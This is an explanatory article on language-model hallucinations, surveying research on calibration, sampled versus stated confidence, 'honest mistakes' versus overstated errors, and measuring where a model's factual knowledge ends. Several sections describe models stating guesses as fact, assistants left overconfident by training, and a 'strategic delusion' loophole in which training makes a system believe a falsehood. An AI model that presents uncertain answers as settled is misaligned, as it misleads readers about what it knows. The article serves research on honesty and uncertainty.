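# Honest mistakes and confident errors in language models: where knowledge ends and how doubt is expressed

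## What does it mean for a language model to know something and to be sure of it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the program is good at predicting which words come next. The parameters come to store a lot of factual information, so a model can name the capital of France without a search engine or database. It can also give a wrong answer in the same tone. Some wrong answers are stable, meaning the model would repeat them however often someone asked. Others are closer to guesses, and the model would answer differently on a second try, though the wording of the first answer gives no sign of this.

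Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that developers should respond to these errors in two complementary ways, by putting more facts into models and by getting models to state honestly how unsure they are about the rest. Judging that argument requires measuring what a model knows, how strongly it favours an answer and how sure it sounds, which don't always match.

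### From probabilities to an answer

A model works in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a question, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of starting the answer. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens before it.

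Suppose a model is asked where Ilse Marwede, an invented nineteenth-century botanist, was born. It gives "Lü" a probability of 0.4 as the first token, "She" 0.3, and "Ilse", "Kiel" and "Rostock" 0.1 each. If the model draws "She", the words "was born in" are almost certain to follow, and then a town, where Lübeck has a probability of 2/3 and Kiel 1/3. The sentence "She was born in Lübeck" then has a probability of 0.3 × 2/3, or 0.2. Asking again starts a new series of draws, which may produce a different town.

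How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the top token, so the same question nearly always gets the same answer, even though the model still gives other tokens some probability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore used two temperatures in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they treated as the model's best answer, then drew ten more at a temperature of 1 to see how much these differed from it.

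### Ten tries at one question

Suppose a model answers the Marwede question ten times: "Lübeck" three times, "She was born in Lübeck" twice, and "Lübeck, Germany", "Ilse Marwede was born in Lübeck", "Kiel", "She was born in Kiel" and "Rostock" once each. A program that compares the answers letter by letter counts seven different ones, the most common given only three times, so the model looks very unsure. But most of the variation is in the phrasing, and a human reader would count three answers: Lübeck seven times, Kiel twice and Rostock once.

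Farquhar and colleagues measure this spread with entropy, which is zero when every sample falls into one group and grows as the samples scatter. If p is the share of samples in each group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups. For the seven strings it is about 1.83, not far below the 2.30 that ten different answers would give. For the three towns it is about 0.80. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues found that entropy over meanings predicted wrong answers clearly better than entropy over wording.

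Grouping answers requires a rule for deciding when two of them mean the same thing. Their rule groups two answers if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a second language model. This can go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The rule put these in separate groups, so the method measured uncertainty where there was hardly any. Newer methods still group answers, but by different rules. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups them by their distance in a numerical representation of meaning before measuring uncertainty.

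Once the answers are grouped, a model's intrinsic confidence in an answer can be defined as how strongly it favours that answer across repeated samples. Yona and colleagues compute this as one minus the share of samples that contradict the answer. Three of the ten samples contradict Lübeck, so the model's intrinsic confidence in Lübeck is 0.7, and its confidence in Kiel is 0.2. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use the share of samples in the largest group, which is also 0.7 here. The two measures can differ when some answers are vague. If one of the seven Lübeck answers had been "in northern Germany" instead, it would not have contradicted Lübeck, so the first measure would have stayed at 0.7. But it would have formed its own group, so the second measure would have dropped to 0.6.

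Ten tries give only a rough estimate, since seven out of ten is compatible with an underlying share anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. This is one reason Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples per question. More fundamentally, agreement among samples does not directly measure truth. If the training text repeated a mistake about Marwede, all ten tries might name the same wrong town, and the intrinsic confidence would be 1. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not catch such consistent errors.

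### How sure the answer sounds

The person who asked about Marwede sees one answer, not ten. Expressed confidence is how sure that answer sounds, based on its wording or a stated number such as "I am 90% sure". Yona and colleagues define it as the probability a reader would assign to the claim based on the language alone. In practice, a language model does the scoring in place of a reader. "She was born in Lübeck" would score close to 1. "I think it was Lübeck, but I'm not certain" might score 0.6, which is much closer to the 0.7 from the samples.

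That second sentence is a hedge, an answer marked as doubtful. A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, usually with some form of "I don't know". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) classes both as expressed uncertainty because both warn the reader, but only the hedge gives an answer. If Marwede did come from Lübeck, the reader gets a true fact with a caution attached, which abstention would have withheld. If she came from Kiel, the hedge passes on an error, though the caution invites the reader to check it.

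Language models often give answers that they neither know nor are sure of. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. The answers contradicted one another, so the model's intrinsic confidence in any of them was low. Yet each reply was only a date, with no sign of doubt, so a reader who saw just one could not have told from it that the model didn't know.

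### When 70% means 70%

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they agree with its accuracy over a large set of questions, so that 70% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.7 are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, whose forecasts of a 70% chance of rain are good if it rains on about 70% of the days that get them. One day's weather is not enough to judge the forecaster, just as the single question about Marwede is not enough to judge a model's calibration. The table shows two invented models, each with 100 questions at each level of confidence.

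| Intrinsic confidence | Questions | Right answers, calibrated model | Right answers, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 52 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 74 |

Real models can resemble either column, depending on their training. A base model has been through only the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models of many sizes and found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. They suggest this is because training tends to make easy improvements in prediction. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time, it would predict its training text better by shifting some probability away from that answer. The later stages, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant, often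 reward good responses rather than accurate probabilities, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that the resulting models were typically overconfident. The public mostly uses these assistants, so when a model gives the same answer seven times out of ten, the chance that the answer is right will often be less than 70%.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, usually measured by AUROC. A score can be perfectly calibrated and still not discriminate between right and wrong answers.

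### The knowledge boundary and rare facts

Confidence describes how consistent a model's answers are with one another, and knowledge requires that they also be true. The knowledge boundary is the line between the facts a model can reliably produce from its own parameters and those it cannot. If Marwede was born in Lübeck, the model answered correctly in seven of ten tries, and whether that counts as knowing depends on how often a researcher thinks a model must be right to be called reliable.

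Whether a model knows something also depends on how the question is worded. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two boundaries. The outward boundary contains the facts a model gets right under every wording the researchers tried, while the wider parametric boundary contains the facts it would get right under at least one possible wording. Only the outward boundary can be observed directly, because nobody can try every wording. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) instead draws the boundary around the questions a model can answer confidently. This is convenient, but it makes confidence part of the definition of knowledge, which is awkward when a model is confident and wrong. It is safer to define the boundary by whether the model's answers are true, and intrinsic confidence by how much they agree with each other,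 true or not.

The distinction between knowing a fact and being sure of it hardly matters for famous facts, because leading models know them and answer questions about them consistently. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that these models increasingly give the same standard answers to common questions, so these questions no longer distinguish one model from another. Problems arise with what researchers call the long tail, the enormous number of facts that each appear in very few documents. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes rarely mentioned people and places, specialist knowledge and little-documented history in this category, and reports that models often answer questions about them with fluent falsehoods when they should express doubt.

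Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a fact's rarity in the training data affects a model's accuracy. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. Questions about rare facts might also be harder, so they trained a smaller model twice, once with the relevant documents for a set of questions and once without. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that removing the documents caused the drop.

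There is a statistical reason to expect this. Birthdays and birthplaces follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that is missing from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for such arbitrary facts, a calibrated base model's error rate must be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The facts that appear once help estimate how many never appear, because when many appear only once, many more of the same kind are probably missing. The result applies only to base models, and the bound would not hold for a model that abstained often enough.

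Rarity no longer means quite what it did in 2022, however, because a strong recent model's difficulty with a rare fact is often in retrieving it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether a model has stored a fact, by giving it the original passage up to the missing name, and whether it can recall the fact when asked. They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without step-by-step reasoning. But even a little-read Wikipedia page is a fairly prominent source, and a model may well not have stored a fact about somebody like Marwede, who might be mentioned only in one obituary and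 on a herbarium label.

Sampling is a fair test of doubt only when a question has one right answer. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) gives the example of a prompt that uses the word "date" ambiguously. A model can respond in several different but adequate ways, and entropy over meanings then scores it as highly uncertain. Rare facts pose a related problem because sources sometimes conflict about them. The evidence that bears on Yona and colleagues' argument therefore comes mostly from short, uncontested factual questions with one clear answer. The models also work without a search tool, since an answer copied from a web page would not show what the model's parameters contain.

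### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers disagree about which of a model's false statements to call hallucinations. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a literature in which the word covers any factually incorrect or nonsensical output, whether the model repeats the error or produces it at random. Yona and colleagues reserve it for confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge does not count. Kim and colleagues want the same restriction, but they found that only 35% of papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

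The hallucination rate depends on which definition is used. If a model starts to say "I'm not sure, but possibly Lübeck" where it used to say "Lübeck", it makes as many errors as before but fewer confident ones, so its hallucination rate falls only if the term is limited to confident errors. "Confabulation", which some authors prefer, is no clearer. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that changes from one try to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that no rewording or change of settings will correct. Wherever "hallucination" appears from here on, the text specifies whether it means any factual error or only a confident one.

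## Which wrong answers are honest mistakes?

A wrong answer can sound sure or unsure, and the model can favour it strongly or weakly, which gives four combinations. Suppose Ilse Marwede was born in Stralsund, but a model names Lübeck. The table shows what the model might write in each case and what ten more tries would produce.

| | Sounds sure | Sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| High intrinsic confidence (all ten tries name Lübeck) | Honest mistake: "She was born in Lübeck." | Needless doubt: "Possibly Lübeck, but I'm not certain." |
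| Low intrinsic confidence (the ten tries name six towns) | Overstated error: "She was born in Lübeck." | Hedged error: "Possibly Lübeck, but I'm not certain." |

An honest mistake is one kind of confident error. Both answers in the "sounds sure" column are confident errors because neither contains any sign of doubt. They are also identically worded, so a reader who sees only one answer can't tell an honest mistake from an overstated error. Telling them apart requires asking the model again.

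Needless doubt is technically also a hedged error, since the model marks a wrong answer as uncertain. It has its own name because the hedge misdescribes how the model behaves. The hedge helps here only because the answer is wrong. If Marwede had been born in Lübeck, it would have cast doubt on a fact the model reliably gets right. Real cases fit the table less neatly, because both kinds of confidence come in degrees. If seven of ten tries name Lübeck, "She was born in Lübeck" somewhat overstates the model's confidence, and a researcher has to decide how much overstatement to tolerate.

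Yona and colleagues call an error an "honest mistake" when the model is genuinely confident in it. They still count it as a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one", because the wording matches the model's internal state, but they call a suitably hedged error "a hypothesis offered for consideration". Their claim that better wording and more knowledge are complementary remedies rests on the difference between the table's rows. Better wording can turn an overstated error into a hedged one because the model has some doubt to express. The model has no doubt about an honest mistake, so they conclude that only more knowledge will help. How much each remedy can achieve depends on how many confident errors fall into each row.

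### What counts as a hallucination

Other researchers draw the line elsewhere, partly because they inherited the word "hallucination" from different tasks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then used it for anything the original document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions without a document, it came to mean factual error in general. The paper proposes a definition that covers all these uses, under which a model hallucinates if it makes a claim that is false according to the task's reference, such as a document, a database or the real world. By this definition, a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature hallucinates, however sure it is,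 because Jon Fosse won the prize.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) instead defines a hallucination as any claim that the training data do not support. A lucky guess is then a hallucination even though it is true, and by implication a falsehood copied from the training data is not. If a model learned from a faulty obituary that Marwede came from Lübeck and repeated it, that honest mistake would be a hallucination under the definitions of Yona and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, but not under this one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) is closer to Yona and colleagues, since it describes hallucinations as inaccurate statements made "with a highly confident tone".

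Of the 91 papers Kim and colleagues reviewed, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a supplied document, and 4% as output that contradicted itself. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. That figure may be too high because it includes papers that acknowledged the difference without acting on it, or too low because it leaves out papers that acknowledged the difference but defined hallucination as unfaithfulness to a document.

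Almost all the first authors in Kim and colleagues' survey wanted a clearer distinction, though few had made one in their own papers. They answered before seeing the survey's hypotheses, which reduces the risk that the hypotheses biased their answers. The twenty-four volunteers may not represent the field, but the gap between what they favoured and what they had done is large.

### Does the new definition only relabel errors?

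Under the narrower definition, extra hedging alone can lower a model's hallucination rate, as Kim and colleagues' experiments with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, show. Of the questions the models got wrong, 36% were ones on which they never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt, however the researchers reworded the prompt. The researchers then added one more instruction to the set of prompts, inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The 36% fell to 4%, and the share of questions classed as expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%, even though the models had learned no new facts.

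Part of that change comes from the way Kim and colleagues assign their labels. If no prompt produces the right answer, they class a question as expressed uncertainty when the model voices doubt under at least one prompt. A user who typed the original question may still have received a confident error.

The redefinition is more than relabelling only if the hedges help readers tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 40 wrong. The first hedges every answer, so it makes no confident errors, but its readers can't tell which answers to check. The second hedges 50 answers, including 35 of the wrong ones. It makes five confident errors, but its hedges are far more useful, because 70% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the others. Counting only confident errors would favour the first model. Yona and colleagues accept that uniform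 hedging is worthless, so they require each hedge to reflect the model's confidence in that particular answer.

Liu and colleagues give some support to the idea that a hedge changes what the model asserts as well as how its error is labelled. They insist that evaluators should not treat "X is likely true" as the same claim as "X is true". But their framework can score a hedge only if it is precise enough to be false, as "X is 70% likely to be true" is. A model that says only "likely" or "possibly" could therefore escape scoring. The safest practice is to report all errors and confident errors side by side, along with how often the model hedged correct answers.

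Separating wrong answers that express uncertainty from confident errors also matters when judging hallucination detectors. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on estimates of uncertainty, scoring answers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a likelier hallucination. Answers that expressed uncertainty averaged 0.61, confident errors that some rewording could correct averaged 0.43, and confident errors that no rewording could correct averaged 0.54. These averages are rough because the detectors differed widely. Still, a detector can look good on a mixed set of errors by flagging the ones that already express uncertainty.

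### Honesty and truthfulness

Calling a mistake honest draws on an older distinction. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system:

- Honest: if it states something, it believes it.
- Undeluded: if it believes something, that thing is true.
- Truthful: if it states something, that thing is true.

A system that is honest and not deluded does not state falsehoods, so a system that states one must be either dishonest or deluded. An honest mistake is a falsehood from a system that is honest but deluded. An overstated error is dishonest in a milder sense, because the model presents as settled something on which its own answers vary. Yona and colleagues make a similar distinction. Eliminating errors requires a model's output to match the external world, whereas faithful expression, which they describe as a form of honesty, requires it to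 match the model's internal state.

Evans and colleagues nevertheless recommend that standards for AI systems focus on truthfulness, because it is hard to establish what a system believes and because a rule that requires only honesty has a loophole, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a false statement and also penalises dishonesty, a system can meet both conditions by coming to believe the falsehood. Faithful expression has a similar loophole. When a model sounds surer than its samples warrant, developers can close the gap by teaching it to hedge, or by training it until its samples all agree. The second method would turn overstated errors into honest mistakes without correcting any of them. This is a practical risk because Nakkiran and colleagues found that the training that turns base models into assistants typically leaves them overconfident.

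Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. A statement that is more likely true than false can still fail this test if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves. Many overstated errors would fail, since the model's own samples disagree. An honest mistake would pass if all the available information pointed the wrong way, but it could still be negligent if AI systems of the time were generally able to spot the error.

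In the case of the faulty obituary, the available information pointed the wrong way. This happens much more often with popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans, tests models on questions that many people answer wrongly. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models generally did worst. A model trained to imitate human writing learns human errors too, and this explanation still matters even though the models tested, such as GPT-3, are long out of date. Evans and colleagues mention one such falsehood, that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

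If a person was taught this superstition and believes it, they are honest when they repeat it, and it seems fair to say the same of a model that gives this answer every time. Evans is more lenient, writing on the AI Alignment Forum that a system that repeats a mistaken expert consensus might even count as truthful. But a model can also give consistent answers by imitation, without believing them. It might repeat the superstition whenever a question sounds like folklore and deny it whenever the question sounds scientific. Ten samples of the folklore question would then all agree, even though the model gives the opposite answer to the scientific one. This is one reason to vary a question's wording as well as repeat it, as Kim and colleagues do.

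### Is agreement among samples a belief?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether researchers can justifiably infer a degree of belief from repeated answers. Their first worry is that the result depends on settings the user chooses. Suppose Lübeck, Kiel and Rostock are single tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, Lübeck's probability becomes 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.91. At a temperature of 2, it is about 0.52. Some software also discards unlikely tokens before sampling, which can raise Lübeck's probability to 1. The model's parameters don't change, so these numbers can't all be its degree of belief.

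Keeling and Street think this problem can be solved. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training, so it is less arbitrary than other settings. But they point out that no known mechanism guarantees that a model's beliefs, if it has any, show up in the spread of its answers. Good calibration would not settle the matter either, because a model could achieve it by imitating a well-calibrated person. They find it plausible that models have degrees of belief but consider the evidence inconclusive.

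Evans and colleagues suggest that better evidence would show that the beliefs researchers ascribe to a system predict what it does and correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, and estimated its confidence from the probability of the answer it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Each increase of 0.1 in first-round confidence predicted a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of abstaining. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any other factor they examined, including question difficulty, but still left much of the variation in abstention unexplained.

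To test for causation, they used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model whose activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, researchers can inspect and change. They averaged the activations on 25 questions where its confidence was high and on 25 where it was low, and took the difference between the two averages as a pattern representing confidence. At full strength, adding the pattern while the model answered other questions lowered abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. The result is less conclusive than it looks because Kumaran and colleagues had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and that of abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent a tendency to abstain. The prediction from the first round does not have this problem, because the model had no option to abstain when they measured its confidence.

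These results make it more reasonable to say that a model's confidence guides its behaviour. They do not show that agreement among samples measures that confidence, since Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. But the two-by-two table can be used without settling whether models have beliefs. Intrinsic confidence is a fact about how a model answers under stated settings, and a mistake is honest, in the sense used here, if its wording matches that confidence. This is a much narrower idea than human honesty, which also involves intentions, so "faithful" is a less loaded word for it.

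### Are a model's hedges only text?

Some researchers reject even this thinner idea. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a language model only moves from one probable token to the next. In their view, a stable answer shows only where the probability is concentrated: "Mode persistence is not belief". They also hold that models have no metacognition (the ability to monitor their own thinking), and that expressions such as "I'm not sure" are "linguistic constructions, not internal confidence signals". On this view, a model writes a hedge for the same reason it writes anything else, because similar words followed similar text in training.

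Even if this is right about where hedges come from, they may still be informative. Yona and colleagues give hedges a meaning that anyone with access to the model can test. "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. A researcher can collect hedged and unhedged answers, ask each question many more times and compare how much the answers vary. If the hedges were uninformative, the answers would vary equally in both groups, and the model would fail the test. Researchers can run this test without deciding whether the model believes anything.

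A model could pass this test without detecting its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues warn that it might learn a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions a rare name. Answers about rare names vary more, so the hedges would match the variation in the model's sampled answers fairly well on average. Comparing questions about equally rare names would help expose such a rule, because the rule would produce the same hedge whether or not the model's answers agreed.

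Experiments on models' internals more directly test the sceptics' claim that there is no confidence signal for a hedge to express. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which models' stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones hardly better than chance. On the same questions, probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, achieved an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8. The sceptics' description roughly fits the stated confidence in these tests, but the models' activations did contain useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

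In other settings, a model's stated confidence does draw on an internal signal. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in answers it had given. They then replaced its activations at the line break just after an answer with those from another question. High ratings fell when the replacement came from a question on which the model had reported low confidence, and low ratings rose when it came from one with high confidence, even though the question and answer being rated had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had no such directional effect, so the activations at the line break carried information about confidence in particular.

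The model had therefore formed an assessment of its answer before it reached the point where it had to state one, which is hard to reconcile with the view that its ratings are only text. The assessment could still come from a crude rule about rare names, since the activations could carry the result of that rule too. The experiment also covers only ratings that the researchers asked for, and a model may produce unprompted hedges in ordinary answers in some other way.

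## How can one find where a model's knowledge ends?

To judge whether a model expresses doubt when it should, researchers need a separate measure of what it knows. They usually ask it questions with known answers, several times each, and count how often it answers correctly, because its parameters are not organised as a list of facts they could look up. They can also train probes to predict from the model's activations whether it will know an answer, or have a program generate new questions to search for the boundary of its knowledge.

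### Counting right answers

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a labelling scheme called SliCK, which later studies have adapted. They needed it to find out which facts were new to Google's PaLM 2-S before training the model further on them. PaLM 2-S was a base model, so they began each prompt with four solved questions to show it what an answer should look like. They tried ten different sets of solved questions for every fact. With each set, they took the model's top answer at a temperature of zero and drew 16 more at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 170 answers per fact. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

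- HighlyKnown: the top answer was right with every set. The model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind.
- MaybeKnown: the top answer was right with some sets. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda, which is right, and sometimes Belmopan.
- WeaklyKnown: the top answer was never right, but at least one of the other samples was. The model's top answers made Scott McGrew a film director or an actor, and only some samples made him a journalist, which he is.
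- Unknown: none of the 170 answers was right. The model placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never in Hubbard County.

About 36% of the facts were Unknown and 24% HighlyKnown, with the rest in between. There is no independent record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues tested the labels by checking whether the Unknown facts stayed unknown. After further training on other questions, the model got at most 3.2% of the Unknown facts right. Labels based on fewer than ten sets of solved questions were less reliable, with more facts classed as Unknown that the model could later answer.

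The cut-offs between groups are conventions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps the four groups but uses 20 prompt variations. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) has three groups, for facts the model gets right always, sometimes or never. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, also use three groups, but with different cut-offs. They ask each question eight times at a temperature of 0.7 and call a fact known if at least 75% of the answers are right, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. The table applies their rule to three invented facts about the botanist Ilse Marwede.

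| Fact | Right answers out of 8 | Share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Lübeck | 7 | 87.5% | Known |
| She published her first book in 1871 | 3 | 37.5% | Weak |
| She studied under Johann Terbrügge | 1 | 12.5% | Unknown |

SliCK would not label the fact about her teacher Unknown, because the model produced the right name once. The count alone cannot distinguish a faint memory from a lucky guess. Aijaz and colleagues also count any hedged answer as wrong, even if it contains the right name, so their labels mix what a model knows with how it words its answers. But this could account for at most 0.21% of the facts labelled unknown, even for the model and language with the most hedging.

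Chance can also affect a label based on eight tries. A model that would name a fact correctly a quarter of the time in the long run still has a 37% chance of getting at most one of eight tries right, in which case the fact would be labelled unknown. Aijaz and colleagues measured this instability by drawing eight new answers for each of 5,004 facts from Gemma-4-12B, one of Google's open-weight models. Of the facts first labelled unknown, 98.9% kept their label, and only one in 1,814 became known. The label stayed the same for 93.3% of known facts but only 59.6% of weak ones. Weak facts change most because they can cross a cut-off in either direction.

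### A map of 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues applied their rule to 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. For each fact, a language model that they did not test wrote one question in Arabic and one in English. They put these questions to five open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters and obtained about 1.58 million labels per model.

For each model, most of the facts were unknown. The unknown share ranged from 67.2% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93.0% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Popularity made a modest difference. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, the unknown share fell from 91% among the least-read tenth of topics to 82% among the most-read tenth.

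The models also tended to lack the same facts. Aijaz and colleagues measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one model lacks facts A, B and C and another lacks B, C and D, they share two of the four facts, an overlap of 0.5. Between models from different families, the overlap was 0.75–0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16–0.61 for known ones.

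These raw figures exaggerate the contrast, because two large sets overlap a lot by chance. If two models each lacked a random 90% of the facts, 81% would be missing from both and 99% from at least one, giving an overlap of 0.82. Their known sets, each 10% of the total, would overlap by only about 0.05. Aijaz and colleagues calculated the overlap expected by chance for each pair of models. The actual overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times that level for unknown facts and 5 to 12 times for known facts. The models seem to have learned many of the same better-documented facts, though each also learned many that the others missed.

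The raw overlap is still useful for applying one model's results to another. Aijaz and colleagues used one model's unknown facts to predict another's, and 76% to 99% of the predictions were right. Predicting that every fact was unknown would have been 4 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

In the Gemma-4 family, going from 12 to 31 billion parameters raised the share of securely known facts from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English, but at least 80% of the facts remained unknown in both languages. The larger model's knowledge mostly added to what the smaller one knew, since 98% of the facts unknown to the 31B model were also unknown to the 12B model. This supports Yona and colleagues' view that developers can't rely on added knowledge alone, at least for models of this size.

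The models' statements that they didn't know an answer were a poor guide to these gaps. Llama-3.1-8B hedged at least once in eight tries on 51.5% of the facts it lacked in Arabic, but on only 5.0% of those it lacked in English. For Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 5.5% in Arabic and 0.1% in English. All five models hedged more in Arabic, so how often a model hedges depends heavily on the language of the question.

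### How many samples are enough?

Using eight samples to label each fact takes a lot of computation at this scale. The whole study took 1,243 hours on machines with eight high-end GPUs each, mostly because some of the models wrote out long reasoning before answering. Aijaz and colleagues therefore tested how well one, two or four samples reproduced the labels from all eight.

One sample is enough to find most unknown facts. When a model's one sampled answer was wrong, the full set of eight samples confirmed the fact as unknown 91–97% of the time. This rate is high partly because the models didn't know the answers to most of the questions. Labelling every fact unknown would have been right 71–88% of the time, so the single sample added 8 to 20 percentage points.

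A single answer also cannot distinguish known facts from weak ones. It is either right or wrong, so the share of right answers is 100% or 0%, and the rule can never return "weak". Among facts that were known or weak on the full count, one sample gave the correct label only 57–79% of the time, two samples 75–87%, and four samples 88–94%.

Sampling every fact once and then resampling only those the model got right takes less compute. For Gemma-4-12B, Aijaz and colleagues estimate that this would cut the work from about 39 machine-hours to seven. A developer who only wants to know where a model should hedge could stop after the first pass, but would miss some facts that the model usually gets right and happened to get wrong that time.

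### How far the map can be trusted

A program marked an answer right if it contained an accepted form of the correct answer. This is difficult with names that have several spellings in two alphabets. In a pilot with 200 English questions, the number of facts counted as known rose from 6 to 30 once Aijaz and colleagues added alternative names to the accepted answers. They later had other language models regrade a sample of the answers. The program's estimated error rate ranged from 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 13.4% for gpt-oss-120B. Most errors were right answers marked wrong, so the true shares of unknown facts are probably somewhat lower than reported. The differences between models are also less certain than they look, because the program graded some models more strictly than others.

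The correct answers seem sound. A model checked 1,500 of them against the Wikipedia sentences they came from and found no contradictions, though for 12.1% the sentence was not enough to tell whether the answer was correct.

The choice of facts matters more than the grading. Aijaz and colleagues picked a subject because they expected it to be thinly covered in training data, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the same models' gaps would be in science or American history. They also tested no proprietary models, whose knowledge of rare facts may be much greater.

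### Reading the boundary before the model answers

A probe can estimate what a model knows without the model generating an answer. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested this on 3,472 people, places and other subjects. They gave a model only the words "This document describes", followed by a name, and recorded its activations at the last token of the name. They then trained a probe to predict from those activations what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. Each subject had about five questions, about details such as a person's birthplace, religion or father.

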